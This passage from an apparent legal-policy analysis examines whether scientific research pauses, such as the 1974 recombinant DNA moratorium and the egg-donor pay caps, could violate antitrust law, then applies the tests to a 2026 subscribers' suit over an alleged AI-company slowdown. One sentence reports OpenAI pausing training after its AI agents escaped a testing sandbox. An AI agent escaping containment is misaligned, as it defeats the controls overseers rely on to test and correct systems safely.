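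Even if it does, scientists would have to stretch the defense to cover a research pause, because most of them have no patients. The nearest equivalents are clinical trial volunteers and laboratory staff, for whom the scientists in charge are directly responsible. A doctor who refused to implant an edited embryo in a patient would fit the defense well. The recombinant DNA signers would fit it only in part, because they were worried about their own staff but also about new bacteria spreading among people they had never met.

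A long moratorium would have trouble with the second and fourth points. A fear that was reasonable when scientists first called for the pause may become unreasonable as evidence comes in, and a committee that has stopped reviewing the evidence won't notice. The 1974 pause compares well with the AMA's boycott in this respect, because the scientists who organized the pause soon met to reconsider it.

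The D.C. Circuit considered a much milder professional rule in *Kreuzer v. American Academy of Periodontology* (1984). Donald Kreuzer, a gum specialist in Washington, challenged the academy's requirement that active members limit their practice to that specialty. The *Wilk* questions can also be applied to such a rule. A dentist who treats only gums may treat them better, but an academy could also ensure good care by testing its members' skills.

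### The suit over egg-donor pay

One scientific society's ethics guideline did lead to an antitrust suit. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), a professional body for fertility specialists, had accepted since at least 1994 that clinics could pay egg donors a reasonable amount. In 2000, its ethics committee calculated a figure from estimates that sperm donors earned $60 to $75 an hour and that an egg donor spent 56 hours in medical settings. At that rate, an egg donor would earn $3,360 to $4,200. The committee allowed somewhat more because egg donation involves more time, risk and discomfort. It said that payments of $5,000 or more required justification and that payments above $10,000 went "beyond what is appropriate".

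The committee did not explain how it got from the first pair of figures to the second, and ASRM never adjusted the caps for inflation. *Setting the Price of Fertility*, an article on the case and its aftermath, describes how the caps spread. More than 95 percent of US fertility clinics belonged to an affiliated body, the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), which followed ASRM's guidelines. In 2005 SART asked independent egg-donor agencies to sign a promise to comply and offered to list the signers on its website. The next year it warned that it would remove from the list any agency that broke the promise.

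Lindsay Kamakahi, an egg donor, filed a class action in April 2011. She claimed that the caps on donor pay were price fixing and illegal per se, and that they would also fail under the rule of reason. Krawiec (2014), a law professor who had criticized the caps since 2009, agreed in *Egg-Donor Price Fixing and Kamakahi v. American Society for Reproductive Medicine*. She saw the caps as a buyers' cartel, in which competing clinics limit what they pay a supplier. She did not expect patients to benefit, because low pay makes donors scarce, so patients will pay more for treatment and the clinics can keep the difference.

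ASRM and SART argued that high payments to egg donors might exploit women who needed money, put a price on human life, and tempt donors to hide their medical histories. They also argued that the caps kept donated eggs affordable for couples of limited means. This last argument was risky because, in making it, they came close to admitting that the caps held prices down.

On March 29, 2013, Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong refused to dismiss the suit. According to The Faculty Lounge's *Sunny Samaritans’ Suit Survives* (2013), she considered the justifications debatable and would not rule out the per se rule at that stage. She also left open an argument that egg donation competes with other ways to earn money, such as selling blood plasma or joining a paid clinical trial, which would make the clinics a small part of a large market.

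In February 2015 a second judge, Joseph Spero (2015), certified a class of donors but excluded the donors' expert reports. The class could sue only over whether the caps violated the Sherman Act. Spero postponed damages until the donors had won on that point (The Faculty Lounge, *Egg Donors with Class*, 2015).

The two sides settled, so no court ever decided whether ethical concerns could justify the caps. Knaub (2016) reported in *Egg Donors Get Pay Limits Axed With Antitrust Settlement* that ASRM would delete the sentence containing the caps. ASRM also agreed not to recommend dollar amounts in future or make membership depend on a pay limit. The named plaintiffs received $5,000 each and their lawyers $1.5 million, while the other donors got no money, as Bucher (2016) noted. In the settlement, ASRM and SART denied any wrongdoing. Spero gave it preliminary approval in March 2016.

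Some commentators had defended ASRM's caps on donor pay on the ground that nobody enforced them. Krawiec replied that the caps could not protect donors unless they worked, and that if they worked, they held down pay. A research moratorium raises the same problem. Scientists who call their pause a mere suggestion will find it harder to argue that it kept the public safe, while those who say that everyone complied help the plaintiff show that it reduced output.

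The settlement changed less than the donors may have hoped. *Setting the Price of Fertility* reports pay rates from more than 500 clinics and agencies, and the average for first-time donors had risen since the suit began. But most firms still paid amounts in line with the old upper cap, and some clinics had not raised their rates in over ten years. The paper attributes this to a shared belief among people in the business that donors should not try to earn as much as they can. Antitrust law cannot forbid such a belief, in that business or in research, so most laboratories might still avoid an experiment even if a court struck down the moratorium on it.

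### Why the pay cap was an easier target than a germline moratorium

In both the egg-donor caps and the calls for a germline moratorium, professional bodies took an ethical position on reproductive medicine, and people who disagreed had reason to feel that it harmed them. Only the caps led to a lawsuit, mainly because they limited a price. Courts have condemned price fixing for more than a century, so Kamakahi's lawyers could ask for the per se rule with some confidence. An appeal to postpone a medical technique does not fit as obviously among the practices courts have already condemned.

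The market for eggs also existed, with thousands of completed transactions, and any donor who had received $5,000 could argue that a clinic would otherwise have offered her more. By contrast, nobody in the United States was selling edited embryos, and the FDA still cannot consider a trial. A plaintiff would have to persuade the court that a product would have existed, that it would have been legal, and that people would have bought it.

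The motives also differ, because every clinic that respected the caps saved money on something it had to buy. A laboratory that holds back from germline editing does not save money at anyone's expense, though makers of somatic treatments might benefit from the absence of a rival. These differences depend on the facts rather than the ethical subject, so a scientific society that capped payments to people who donate embryos for research would be very close to ASRM's position.

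### Harm to people outside the market

Scientists have a better argument for a pause than the engineers had for their bidding rule. Stevens reasoned that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, because buyers can choose among the offers. This works well if the buyer bears the risk, but people who live near a laboratory have not bought anything from it. If a dangerous organism escapes, they suffer the harm, and no rival laboratory could have won their business by being more careful. Felstead (2026) makes this point about frontier AI companies in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and thinks a court might be more charitable toward a monitored pause when the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction.

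Scientists who pause an experiment also differ from the engineers in what they object to. The engineers were willing to design any bridge as long as they did not have to bid for it, so their objection was to competition itself. The scientists object to the experiment, which would be just as dangerous if only one laboratory could do it. Their defense therefore does not have to assume that competition is unreasonable, an assumption the Supreme Court rejected. They would lose this advantage if they argued that rivalry was making laboratories careless, because that is the engineers' argument.

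Even so, the precedents are mostly against them. A collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer, and Stevens wrote explicitly of harm to "the public at large". The AMA also claimed that chiropractic was dangerous, whether or not it competed with medicine. Doyle replied that even a genuine and well-informed concern for the general public does not legally excuse economic measures against a competitor. His patient-care defense covers only people for whom the doctor has taken responsibility, so it excludes the people this argument is about.

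The usual reply is that such decisions belong to Congress. Legislators answer to the whole public, while experts can be wrong about a rival method or have a stake in stopping it, as the AMA's boycott showed. Congress can also create exemptions, as it has for farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers. Felstead points out that a law requiring a halt would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy, but he considers such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

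The weakness of this reply is that Congress may act too late. Congress was still debating recombinant DNA two years after the pause had ended. If a single accident could do permanent damage, a remedy that arrives years later may be useless. Each laboratory can stop on its own in the meantime, but that does not protect the public from laboratories that continue.

This is a strong policy argument for letting scientists act first in an emergency. Under current law, though, a court would probably accept the reply whenever a pause takes a real product or service off the market. Harm to outsiders is probably more useful earlier in the case, as a reason not to apply the per se rule. In *Wilk*, Doyle rejected that rule partly because of evidence that the doctors were concerned for patients. If the case reaches the rule of reason and the pause has had little effect on competition, the scientists may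 never need to justify it.

### Terms that make a pause easier to defend

Drafters of a pause cannot change the law on safety, but four features of the pause can help them limit the harm to competition and avoid an argument that they ignored a milder option.

1. **Narrow scope.** The engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, which is why Blackmun voted against it. By the same reasoning, the 2015 *Nature* comment against all editing of human embryos would be harder to defend than a call that covered only pregnancies.
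2. **A time limit.** In *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), an early source of the rule of reason, an English court upheld a promise not to compete with the buyer of a bakery, because it was limited in time and place. A pause that expires unless its organizers renew it on current evidence also avoids the AMA's mistake of keeping a boycott going after the facts had changed.
3. **Open criteria.** ASRM could not easily show how a $5,000 threshold protected anyone, because it had never explained the figure. Organizers should publish the evidence for the hazard and say what findings would end the pause. They should also give scientists who want to continue a real chance to reply.
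4. **No penalties for outsiders.** Participants are on safer ground if they restrict only their own work. The AMA used its influence over hospitals, and SART put pressure on agencies that were not members. A suppliers' boycott of germline research would create the same kind of risk.

None of these features would protect an agreement that a court considered illegal per se. They can also conflict with the measures that make a pause effective. Felstead observes that firm commitments, a duty to notify others, verification and consequences for defectors all help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists. The 1974 pause held without inspections or penalties, but rival companies with a valuable product almost ready to sell would probably want more assurance.

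## Who could have sued, and why nobody did

No antitrust lawsuit over a research pause has come to light. To sue over the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, a private plaintiff would have needed a loss of a kind the law recognizes. The Justice Department could have sued without such a loss, but it had little reason to. The FTC's authority over most of the people involved was doubtful.

### What a private plaintiff must show

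The Clayton Act gives treble damages to anyone "injured in his business or property" by an antitrust violation. This excludes many people who might resent a moratorium. A patient whose treatment arrives late has been injured in health, not in business or property. A biologist who loses a discovery to a colleague would also struggle to show that scientific credit is property.

Even a financial loss may not be enough to sue. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977). Brunswick sold bowling equipment on credit. When the bowling boom ended in the early 1960s and many bowling centers stopped paying, Brunswick took over some of them and kept them open. Three competing centers sued, arguing that they would have earned more if the failing centers had closed. A jury awarded them $2,358,030, and after trebling and a correction the judgment came to $6,575,040.

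The Court unanimously set the award aside. The three centers had lost money because their competitors stayed in business, and antitrust law does not protect anyone from that. A plaintiff must prove antitrust injury, meaning a loss caused by the harm to competition that makes the conduct illegal.

*Twenty-One Years of Antitrust Injury* (Jacobson and Greer, 1998) says that nobody asked about antitrust injury before this ruling in January 1977. Someone who sued in 1974 over the pause would therefore not have had to show antitrust injury at first, but would have had to if the case was still going when the ruling came. The Supreme Court (1986) extended the requirement to private plaintiffs who seek only an injunction.

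A buyer could probably show antitrust injury if it had fewer products to choose from because rival laboratories agreed to pause their research. A laboratory that ignored the pause could not, because it would have gained a lead over the laboratories that stopped. A laboratory that joined would have to explain why it should recover damages for a sacrifice it chose to make.

Courts also consider standing, which in antitrust mostly depends on whether the plaintiff's loss is direct enough and whether someone else is better placed to sue. An enzyme supplier whose orders fell during the pause would have trouble establishing standing because its loss was indirect. A company that the participants deliberately shut out would have a much stronger claim.

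Private plaintiffs have four years to sue for damages, according to the *Antitrust Law* chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 biotechnology report. Counted from the last day of the 1974–75 pause, that period ended in February 1979. By then Genentech had existed for almost three years and had announced bacterial production of human insulin, so companies had some time to decide that the pause had cost them money. Courts sometimes start the four-year period later if a loss was too speculative to prove at first. But a company making this argument in the 1980s would have had to trace its loss to a seven-month pause in the previous decade.

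The time limit for suing over the most recent appeals has not yet run out. A company harmed immediately by the May 2025 call for a germline moratorium would have until May 2029 to sue.

### What a lost sale would have been worth

Suppose a company in 1974 had a $500,000 contract to sell a hormone made by bacteria, production would have cost $300,000, and the pause made the company lose the contract permanently. Its damages would start from the $200,000 in lost profit, not the full contract price.

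| | Hypothetical company | Actual position in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales of recombinant products | $500,000 | $0 |
| Production costs saved | $300,000 | $0 |
| Lost profit | $200,000 | $0 |
| Treble damages | $600,000 | $0 |

Nobody sold a recombinant product in 1974, so no company could have claimed treble damages for lost sales of an existing one. A company might have argued that the pause delayed its first product by seven months, but it would have needed evidence of when it would have started selling, at what price and to whom.

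The cost of suing would also have deterred plaintiffs. In *Brunswick*, the trial court awarded the bowling centers $446,977 in costs and attorneys' fees, equal to about three-quarters of the hypothetical company's treble damages. The centers lost this award on appeal.

Private plaintiffs have much less work to do if the government has already won a case on the same facts. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that many private antitrust suits follow successful government litigation. The government brought no case over the pause, so private plaintiffs would not have had this advantage.

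### The Justice Department's discretion

The Justice Department chooses its own cases and does not have to show that it lost anything. Its record suggests that it was looking for restrictions beyond the joint research itself. As of 1984, according to *Antitrust Law*, it had never challenged a pure research joint venture without additional restrictions. In the previous 15 years it had formally challenged only one joint research arrangement, in which carmakers had allegedly agreed to delay installing existing exhaust-control devices or to stall improvements to them. The carmakers settled under a court order that barred them from preventing or delaying such devices.

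The emissions case suggests that antitrust law can also cover agreements not to do something. But the carmakers were commercial rivals with working devices, and each could save money if none of them had to install one. The scientists of 1974 had no product and saved nothing at a customer's expense. The carmakers' alleged agreement would also have prolonged pollution, while the scientists' pause was meant to prevent an accident. Judges may have to ignore that difference, but prosecutors can consider it when deciding which cases to pursue.

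The scientists' professional standing would not have protected them. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the criminal convictions of the American Medical Association and a local medical society for conspiring against a nonprofit health plan. Timing is probably a better explanation for why nobody sued. The four-year limit on damages claims does not apply when the Justice Department asks for an injunction, but from March 1975 there was no private pause left for an injunction to stop.

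### The FTC's limited power over nonprofits

Section 4 of the FTC Act limits the FTC's authority over corporations to those "organized to carry on business" for their own profit or that of their members. When the Berg letter came out, the Eighth Circuit's *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1969) was an important ruling on how this limit applied to charities. The case also closely resembles an ethical boycott by scientists.

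Hospitals and a nonprofit blood bank in Kansas City refused to accept blood from two commercial blood banks. The FTC also accused them of telling the commercial banks' customers that blood from those banks could not replace what they had received from the hospitals. An FTC hearing examiner found that the hospitals and their partners considered commercial trade in blood immoral, and that they had knowingly joined a plan that would restrain a commercial bank's trade. In 1966 the FTC ordered them to stop, with two of its five commissioners dissenting.

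The appeals court canceled the order because the FTC had no power over genuine charities. The FTC had argued that a charity makes a profit if it can use surplus income to sustain itself or expand. The judges rejected this argument and gave "profit" its ordinary meaning. They did not decide whether the boycott was legal.

The FTC had also named pathologists and administrators individually, since the act covers "persons" and makes no exception for those not acting for profit. The judges called them "public-spirited volunteers" and held that the FTC could not get around the limit on its power by naming a charity's people instead of the charity. The scientists who signed the Berg letter as members of an Academy committee could have made a similar argument, though it would have been weaker for any signer with a personal financial interest in the outcome.

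Professional associations get less protection. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could sue a nonprofit association that gives its for-profit members substantial economic benefits. The California Dental Association, whose members included about three-quarters of the state's dentists, lobbied for them and helped them obtain insurance and loans. It had claimed that some of its services could be worth between $22,739 and $65,127 to a member. The Court added that a "proximate relation to lucre must appear", and that an organization devoted solely to professional education might be outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

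But the Court sided with the dentists on the standard of review. It held that a quick look was not enough to condemn their advertising rules, because it was not obvious that the rules harmed competition. A scientific society could cite this holding if someone challenged one of its rules about research.

Under these decisions, the National Academy of Sciences and Stanford would probably be outside the FTC's jurisdiction. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine would probably be within it, because it is a trade body for companies. The American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy is harder to classify, because its status depends on what it does for its members' businesses. None of them can rely on Section 4 of the FTC Act against the Justice Department or a private plaintiff, because the Sherman and Clayton Acts contain no such limit.

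Nonprofits may also face an FTC investigation even if the agency cannot sue them. In a dispute with the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), a medical nonprofit, the FTC (2026) asserted that it could demand information from any legal entity. In May 2026 a federal judge in Washington paused the FTC's investigations of WPATH and the Endocrine Society because both groups were likely to prove that the agency had retaliated against them for protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026).

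The FTC's *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) explains that the agency withdrew the demand the judge had blocked. In June, however, the FTC and four states sued WPATH (ABC News, *Federal Trade Commission sues leading transgender health group*, 2026). In July the Washington court declined to stop that suit, which was before a court in Texas. Tushnet's *DDC won’t protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex* (2026) criticizes the Texas litigation. The suit concerns allegedly misleading statements, not competition, but it shows that a professional body can face a costly federal case over a scientific position. Scientists should therefore not assume that the agencies will always leave them alone.

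### Official encouragement and legal compulsion

Federal science agencies were involved in the 1974 pause early on. Fredrickson records that Herman Lewis of the National Science Foundation observed the April 1974 meeting at MIT where Berg's committee planned its letter. An NIH observer attended the September meeting that planned Asilomar. It would have been awkward for the Justice Department to bring an antitrust case against NIH-funded scientists over a pause that federal officials had watched take shape and that NIH had followed with its own restrictions.

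That would have been embarrassing, but not a legal defense. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for price fixing, although the companies argued that federal officials had known about their program and tacitly approved it. The Court held that approval from officials with no authority to grant an exemption did not protect the companies. In *Goldfarb*, it later took a similar view of encouragement by a state.

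Legal compulsion is a defense to an antitrust claim, whether it comes from a statute or a binding grant condition. NIH's interim rules gave federally supported laboratories this defense for the experiments the rules restricted, but not for the months before the rules existed. Private companies that later followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily did not have this defense, because the government had only encouraged them to comply.

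Encouragement can still make a government lawsuit much less likely. At an FBI conference in 2009, five companies that make DNA to order decided that their industry needed better security. They founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common procedure for screening customers and orders. About 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA manufacturers soon belonged, according to *Soft on Crime* (Lawrence 2023). In 2017 the members added a rule against making sequences unique to the smallpox virus, following a nonbinding World Health Organization recommendation. They also turned down an academic team that wanted the building blocks of a virus similar to smallpox.

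A lawyer for a rejected customer could call this a group boycott, because competing suppliers follow a common rule on what they refuse to sell. Lawrence argues that the antitrust agencies have encouraged security collaborations through nonbinding guidance, and that the government has sometimes chosen not to enforce the law strictly against joint ventures it favored. But such guidance does not stop a customer from suing.

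Scientists can get a more specific assurance by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Electric power companies requested one before sharing cybersecurity information, because participants in an earlier program had hesitated until the department cleared that program. The organizers of the 1974 pause are not known to have requested a letter. A favorable one would have reduced the risk of a government suit but would not have bound private plaintiffs.

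### Ranking the reasons for the silence

There is no known record of anyone considering a suit over the 1974 pause and deciding against it, so every explanation is partly inference. The explanations below are ranked by how well they fit both the pause and later disputes.

| Rank | Explanation | Evidence | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No market | Nobody sold a recombinant product, and the Asilomar organizers knew of no practical application in June 1975. | That the lack of damages kept plaintiffs away. |
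| 2 | No injured rival | No company is known to have complained that the pause cost it business. | That no such company existed. A small one might have kept quiet. |
| 3 | No penalties | The letter contained none, so anyone who disagreed could legally continue. | That informal pressure from colleagues did not amount to a penalty. |
| 4 | Government endorsement | Federal observers attended planning meetings, and NIH paid most of the cost of Asilomar and adopted its provisional statement. | That this influenced the Justice Department, which is not known to have considered a case. |
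| 5 | Real legality | The pause mostly covered basic research that nobody sold. | That potential plaintiffs knew this. No lawyer is known to have given such advice at the time. |
| 6 | Short duration | The private pause lasted a little over seven months. | That people would have sued if it had lasted longer. |
| 7 | Public sympathy | Fredrickson reports that people later went to court to forbid the research, not to restart it. | That public opinion deterred anyone with a good claim. |

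The suit over egg-donor pay is the best evidence that the lack of a market is the main reason nobody sued over research moratoria, because the egg donors had something to sell. Calls for a germline moratorium have continued for more than a decade without a known suit, even though competing companies have joined some of them. No germline product has been on sale either.

The germline calls also weaken the general explanation that nobody sued because the pauses were short. So does *PolyGram*, in which an even shorter pause was illegal. Public sympathy is the weakest explanation because it did not stop the Justice Department from suing the Ivy League and MIT over student aid.

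Government endorsement can explain why the federal government did not sue, but not why private parties did not. The hardest explanation to rank is that the pause was lawful. The 1974 pause quite possibly was, but that would explain the lack of lawsuits only if potential plaintiffs or their lawyers had considered its legality, and none is known to have done so.

### When an embryo-editing start-up could sue

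The answer could change if organizations that sell goods or services agreed not to deal with a particular company. For example, a US start-up might be doing lawful, privately funded laboratory research on embryo editing when, after a call for a moratorium, its suppliers, investors, journals and clinical partners agree among themselves to refuse to deal with it. No such agreement is known, and the strength of the start-up's claim would vary with each kind of refusal.

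The start-up's best claim would be over reagents. Suppose it would have paid competing suppliers $400,000 for chemicals and equipment, but their agreement forces it to spend $900,000 elsewhere. It has lost $500,000, which becomes $1.5 million when trebled. This is antitrust injury because the price rose when the suppliers stopped competing for its order. The loss is also direct, because the start-up was the suppliers' target. The court could calculate the loss from the two prices, without estimating what an edited embryo might someday sell for.

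Clinical partners could reply that the start-up lost nothing through their agreement, because Congress bars the FDA from considering a trial. This reply would fail if Congress dropped the restriction. Until then, the start-up might base a claim on refusals by clinics abroad, but it would have to show that those refusals directly affected American commerce.

A claim over refused funding would depend on who refused. In the Ninth Circuit, the Humane Society ruling would help charitable foundations but not venture capital firms, which invest for profit. The start-up would still have to identify money it would otherwise have received, which could be difficult because Preventive has found investors since the 2025 call.

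The case against **journals** would be the weakest. A start-up that cannot publish may look less credible to investors, but that loss is indirect and hard to measure. Each journal is also free to reject a paper under its own ethical policy.

The Kansas City case suggests that the FTC could act against for-profit suppliers but probably not against a university clinic or a journal run by a charity. The start-up could sue all of them under the Sherman Act if it could prove that they had agreed. An email in which a supplier gave the 2025 call as its reason for refusing an order would show only that the call had persuaded it. The start-up would have much stronger evidence of an agreement if the supplier had written that the other suppliers had promised to refuse too.

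## Applying the tests to AI companies, nonprofit laboratories and laboratory staff

No antitrust suit is known to have resulted from more than fifty years of scientific moratoria, but one was filed six days after a proposal to slow down AI development. The defendants are frontier AI companies, which produce the most capable AI models through long, expensive computation, called training, and sell access to them. Unlike the scientists behind the 1974 moratorium, these companies sell competing products, and their customers can claim a loss.

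### The subscribers' suit

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal trial court for Northern California on September 18, 2026. They pay for the defendants' services (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini) and want to represent everyone in the country with a paid subscription to one of them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, in violation of Section 1, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

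Most of their evidence comes from September 12, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

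The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances. In their words, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They also rely on a September 15 statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

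The executives' statements are better evidence of an agreement than the parallel conduct in *Twombly*, because the executives were answering one another. But an executive who agrees with an essay has not necessarily promised to do what it proposes. The reported statements set no speed, starting date or method of checking compliance, so a court could read them as four opinions about policy. Lehane's statement shows that three of the companies were in contact, but not what they agreed. It does not mention SpaceXAI.

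The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July 2026. That month more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI. The plaintiffs point out that high-ranking employees of several leading companies signed the letter, and that it acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

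The letter is protected petitioning because it is a request to the government, though a judge may still admit it as evidence of what the companies wanted. It helps the plaintiffs show motive, because it suggests that each company would slow down only if its rivals did too. It is weak evidence of an agreement, because the employees would have had less reason to ask the government for help if their companies had already made a private deal.

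The plaintiffs argue that a slower race would make a paid subscription less valuable. That loss would be antitrust injury, and it would be direct because subscribers buy from the companies themselves. Its size would be hard to prove because the alleged agreement was less than a week old when they sued, and they would have to show what the models could have done without it. Their request for an injunction is easier to support because it requires only a threatened loss.

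Even a small loss per person could produce a very large claim. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $2 a month less for one year, and the class had ten million members. Each would lose $24, for a total of $240 million, or $720 million when trebled.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies are faking their safety concerns. They don't need to, since the engineers' society lost in the Supreme Court even though no court had rejected its safety claim. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if for-profit companies control its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs also do not object if a company decides by itself to slow down. On September 26, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Under the plaintiffs' theory, that pause is lawful unless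 OpenAI coordinated it with a rival.

No ruling in the case has come to light.

### The requests for an antitrust waiver

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. Officials would not have to take part, he wrote, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

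According to Stan, the plaintiffs say that no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption, and no agency has ordered the companies to slow down. They present Amodei's request as proof that the companies recognized their conduct as coordination, and the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. Neither inference is very strong. A company may ask for legal clearance because it is careful, and the work Altman described could be safety testing that involves no slowdown.

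A waiver of the kind Amodei described would let executives talk about hazards, but a promise to stop training would need separate protection. An agency could not provide full protection, because private plaintiffs could still sue even if the agency chose not to. Congress could provide it, as it did for the medical residency match.

Earlier in 2026, before the September statements, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No exemption had become law when the subscribers sued. The companies appear to have sought more than the senators' version offered. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

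"Moat-digging" is business slang for building barriers against competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why industry leaders would want rules that he thought could bankrupt them. Criticism also came from beyond Republican officeholders, with Hanley and Rao (2026) calling the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

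One senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption could let today's leading companies decide how fast the whole industry moves. But the companies' positions are less contradictory than they seem to Ferguson, since a company might sincerely want a law that binds everyone and also want permission to coordinate until Congress passes one. Their willingness to accept an exemption with an end date and outside supervision would be a better test of their sincerity.

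### The agencies' inquiry into guidance

Companies could also get some reassurance from the enforcement agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department announced that the two agencies were considering new guidance and asked the public what the guidance should cover. The department's examples included joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, information sharing and labor collaborations, but not research pauses or AI safety.

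The agencies moved the deadline for comments from April 24 to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). Felstead notes that several commenters requested protection for safety cooperation among AI companies.

The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed antitrust exceptions for particular industries. The law firm Wiley Rein summarizes their comment in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). The attorneys general accept that competitors can benefit consumers by working together and want the rule of reason to remain the main test for such projects. They would not extend it to "naked" restraints, which limit competition without being part of any useful joint project. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, signed the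 comment. A state can sue even if the federal agencies decide not to.

As of August 13, the agencies had not said how they would respond. In November, antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, were still asking for guidance. Even final guidelines would state only how the agencies read the law, and subscribers could still sue.

### Why the research-cooperation statute does not help

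Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to reassure competitors who do research together. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff may be limited to actual damages instead of treble damages. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the act defines a joint venture broadly. The definition covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so joint work on AI safety could qualify.

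An agreement not to do research does not qualify under the act, which expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead explains. The act also generally excludes restrictions on the participants' other research, unless they are reasonably necessary to protect the venture's confidential information. Scientists whose only joint activity is agreeing to stop an experiment do not have a joint research venture.

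A short halt might still be lawful as part of real joint research. Suppose two companies agree to test each other's unreleased models and to delay both releases for three weeks while they wait for the results. They could rely on the ancillary restraints doctrine, under which courts allow a restriction that is subordinate and reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration. The state attorneys general want new guidance to emphasize that a restriction does not qualify merely because it accompanies a lawful project. The two companies would therefore have to explain why the tests would fail if either released its model early.

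OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but it focused on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared antitrust scrutiny from regulators.

He proposes that Congress amend the act to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, as long as the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review. He also suggests copying a 2015 law that exempts sharing information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would help companies warn one another about a dangerous model, but it would not let them agree to stop building one.

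### University researchers who defer a class of experiments

Suppose professors at ten universities publish a joint promise not to run experiments in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor until they have worked out how to contain such a system. Their promise is an agreement under antitrust law, and petitioning protection would not cover it. The political boycott defense is untested for scientists.

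Nonprofit laboratories' best defense is that a moratorium on their experiments does not restrain trade or commerce, because the experiments, like the recombinant DNA work paused in 1974, would have produced papers, not sales. Few people could show a financial loss from the moratorium either.

But AI research has much closer ties to business than recombinant DNA research had in 1974. A university project may use a company's money, computers or unreleased models, and a professor may work part-time for that company. If a company pays for the experiments, an agreement among professors to refuse its contracts restrains commerce. The professors could reduce the antitrust risk by promising to stop only their own unsponsored experiments and leaving each university to decide separately which contracts to accept.

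A pause limited in this way might be legally safe but ineffective, because companies could continue the same work. Broader appeals have also failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause certain training for six months. Felstead notes that no laboratory paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter. The letter created little antitrust exposure for AI companies because it produced no commitment among them.

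### Nonprofit institutes that release or license models

If several nonprofit institutes that train AI models agree to stop offering one type because criminals could misuse it, their antitrust risk depends heavily on whether they charge for the models.

If the institutes sell licenses, the agreement plainly restrains commerce, because each institute is withholding something that customers would pay for. An institute's charitable purpose does not change that. A court rejected MIT's argument that its student aid was charity rather than commerce. A would-be licensee could sue over the higher price it had to pay elsewhere. The institutes would also risk the per se rule, since a court might see a joint refusal to license competing models as a cut in output.

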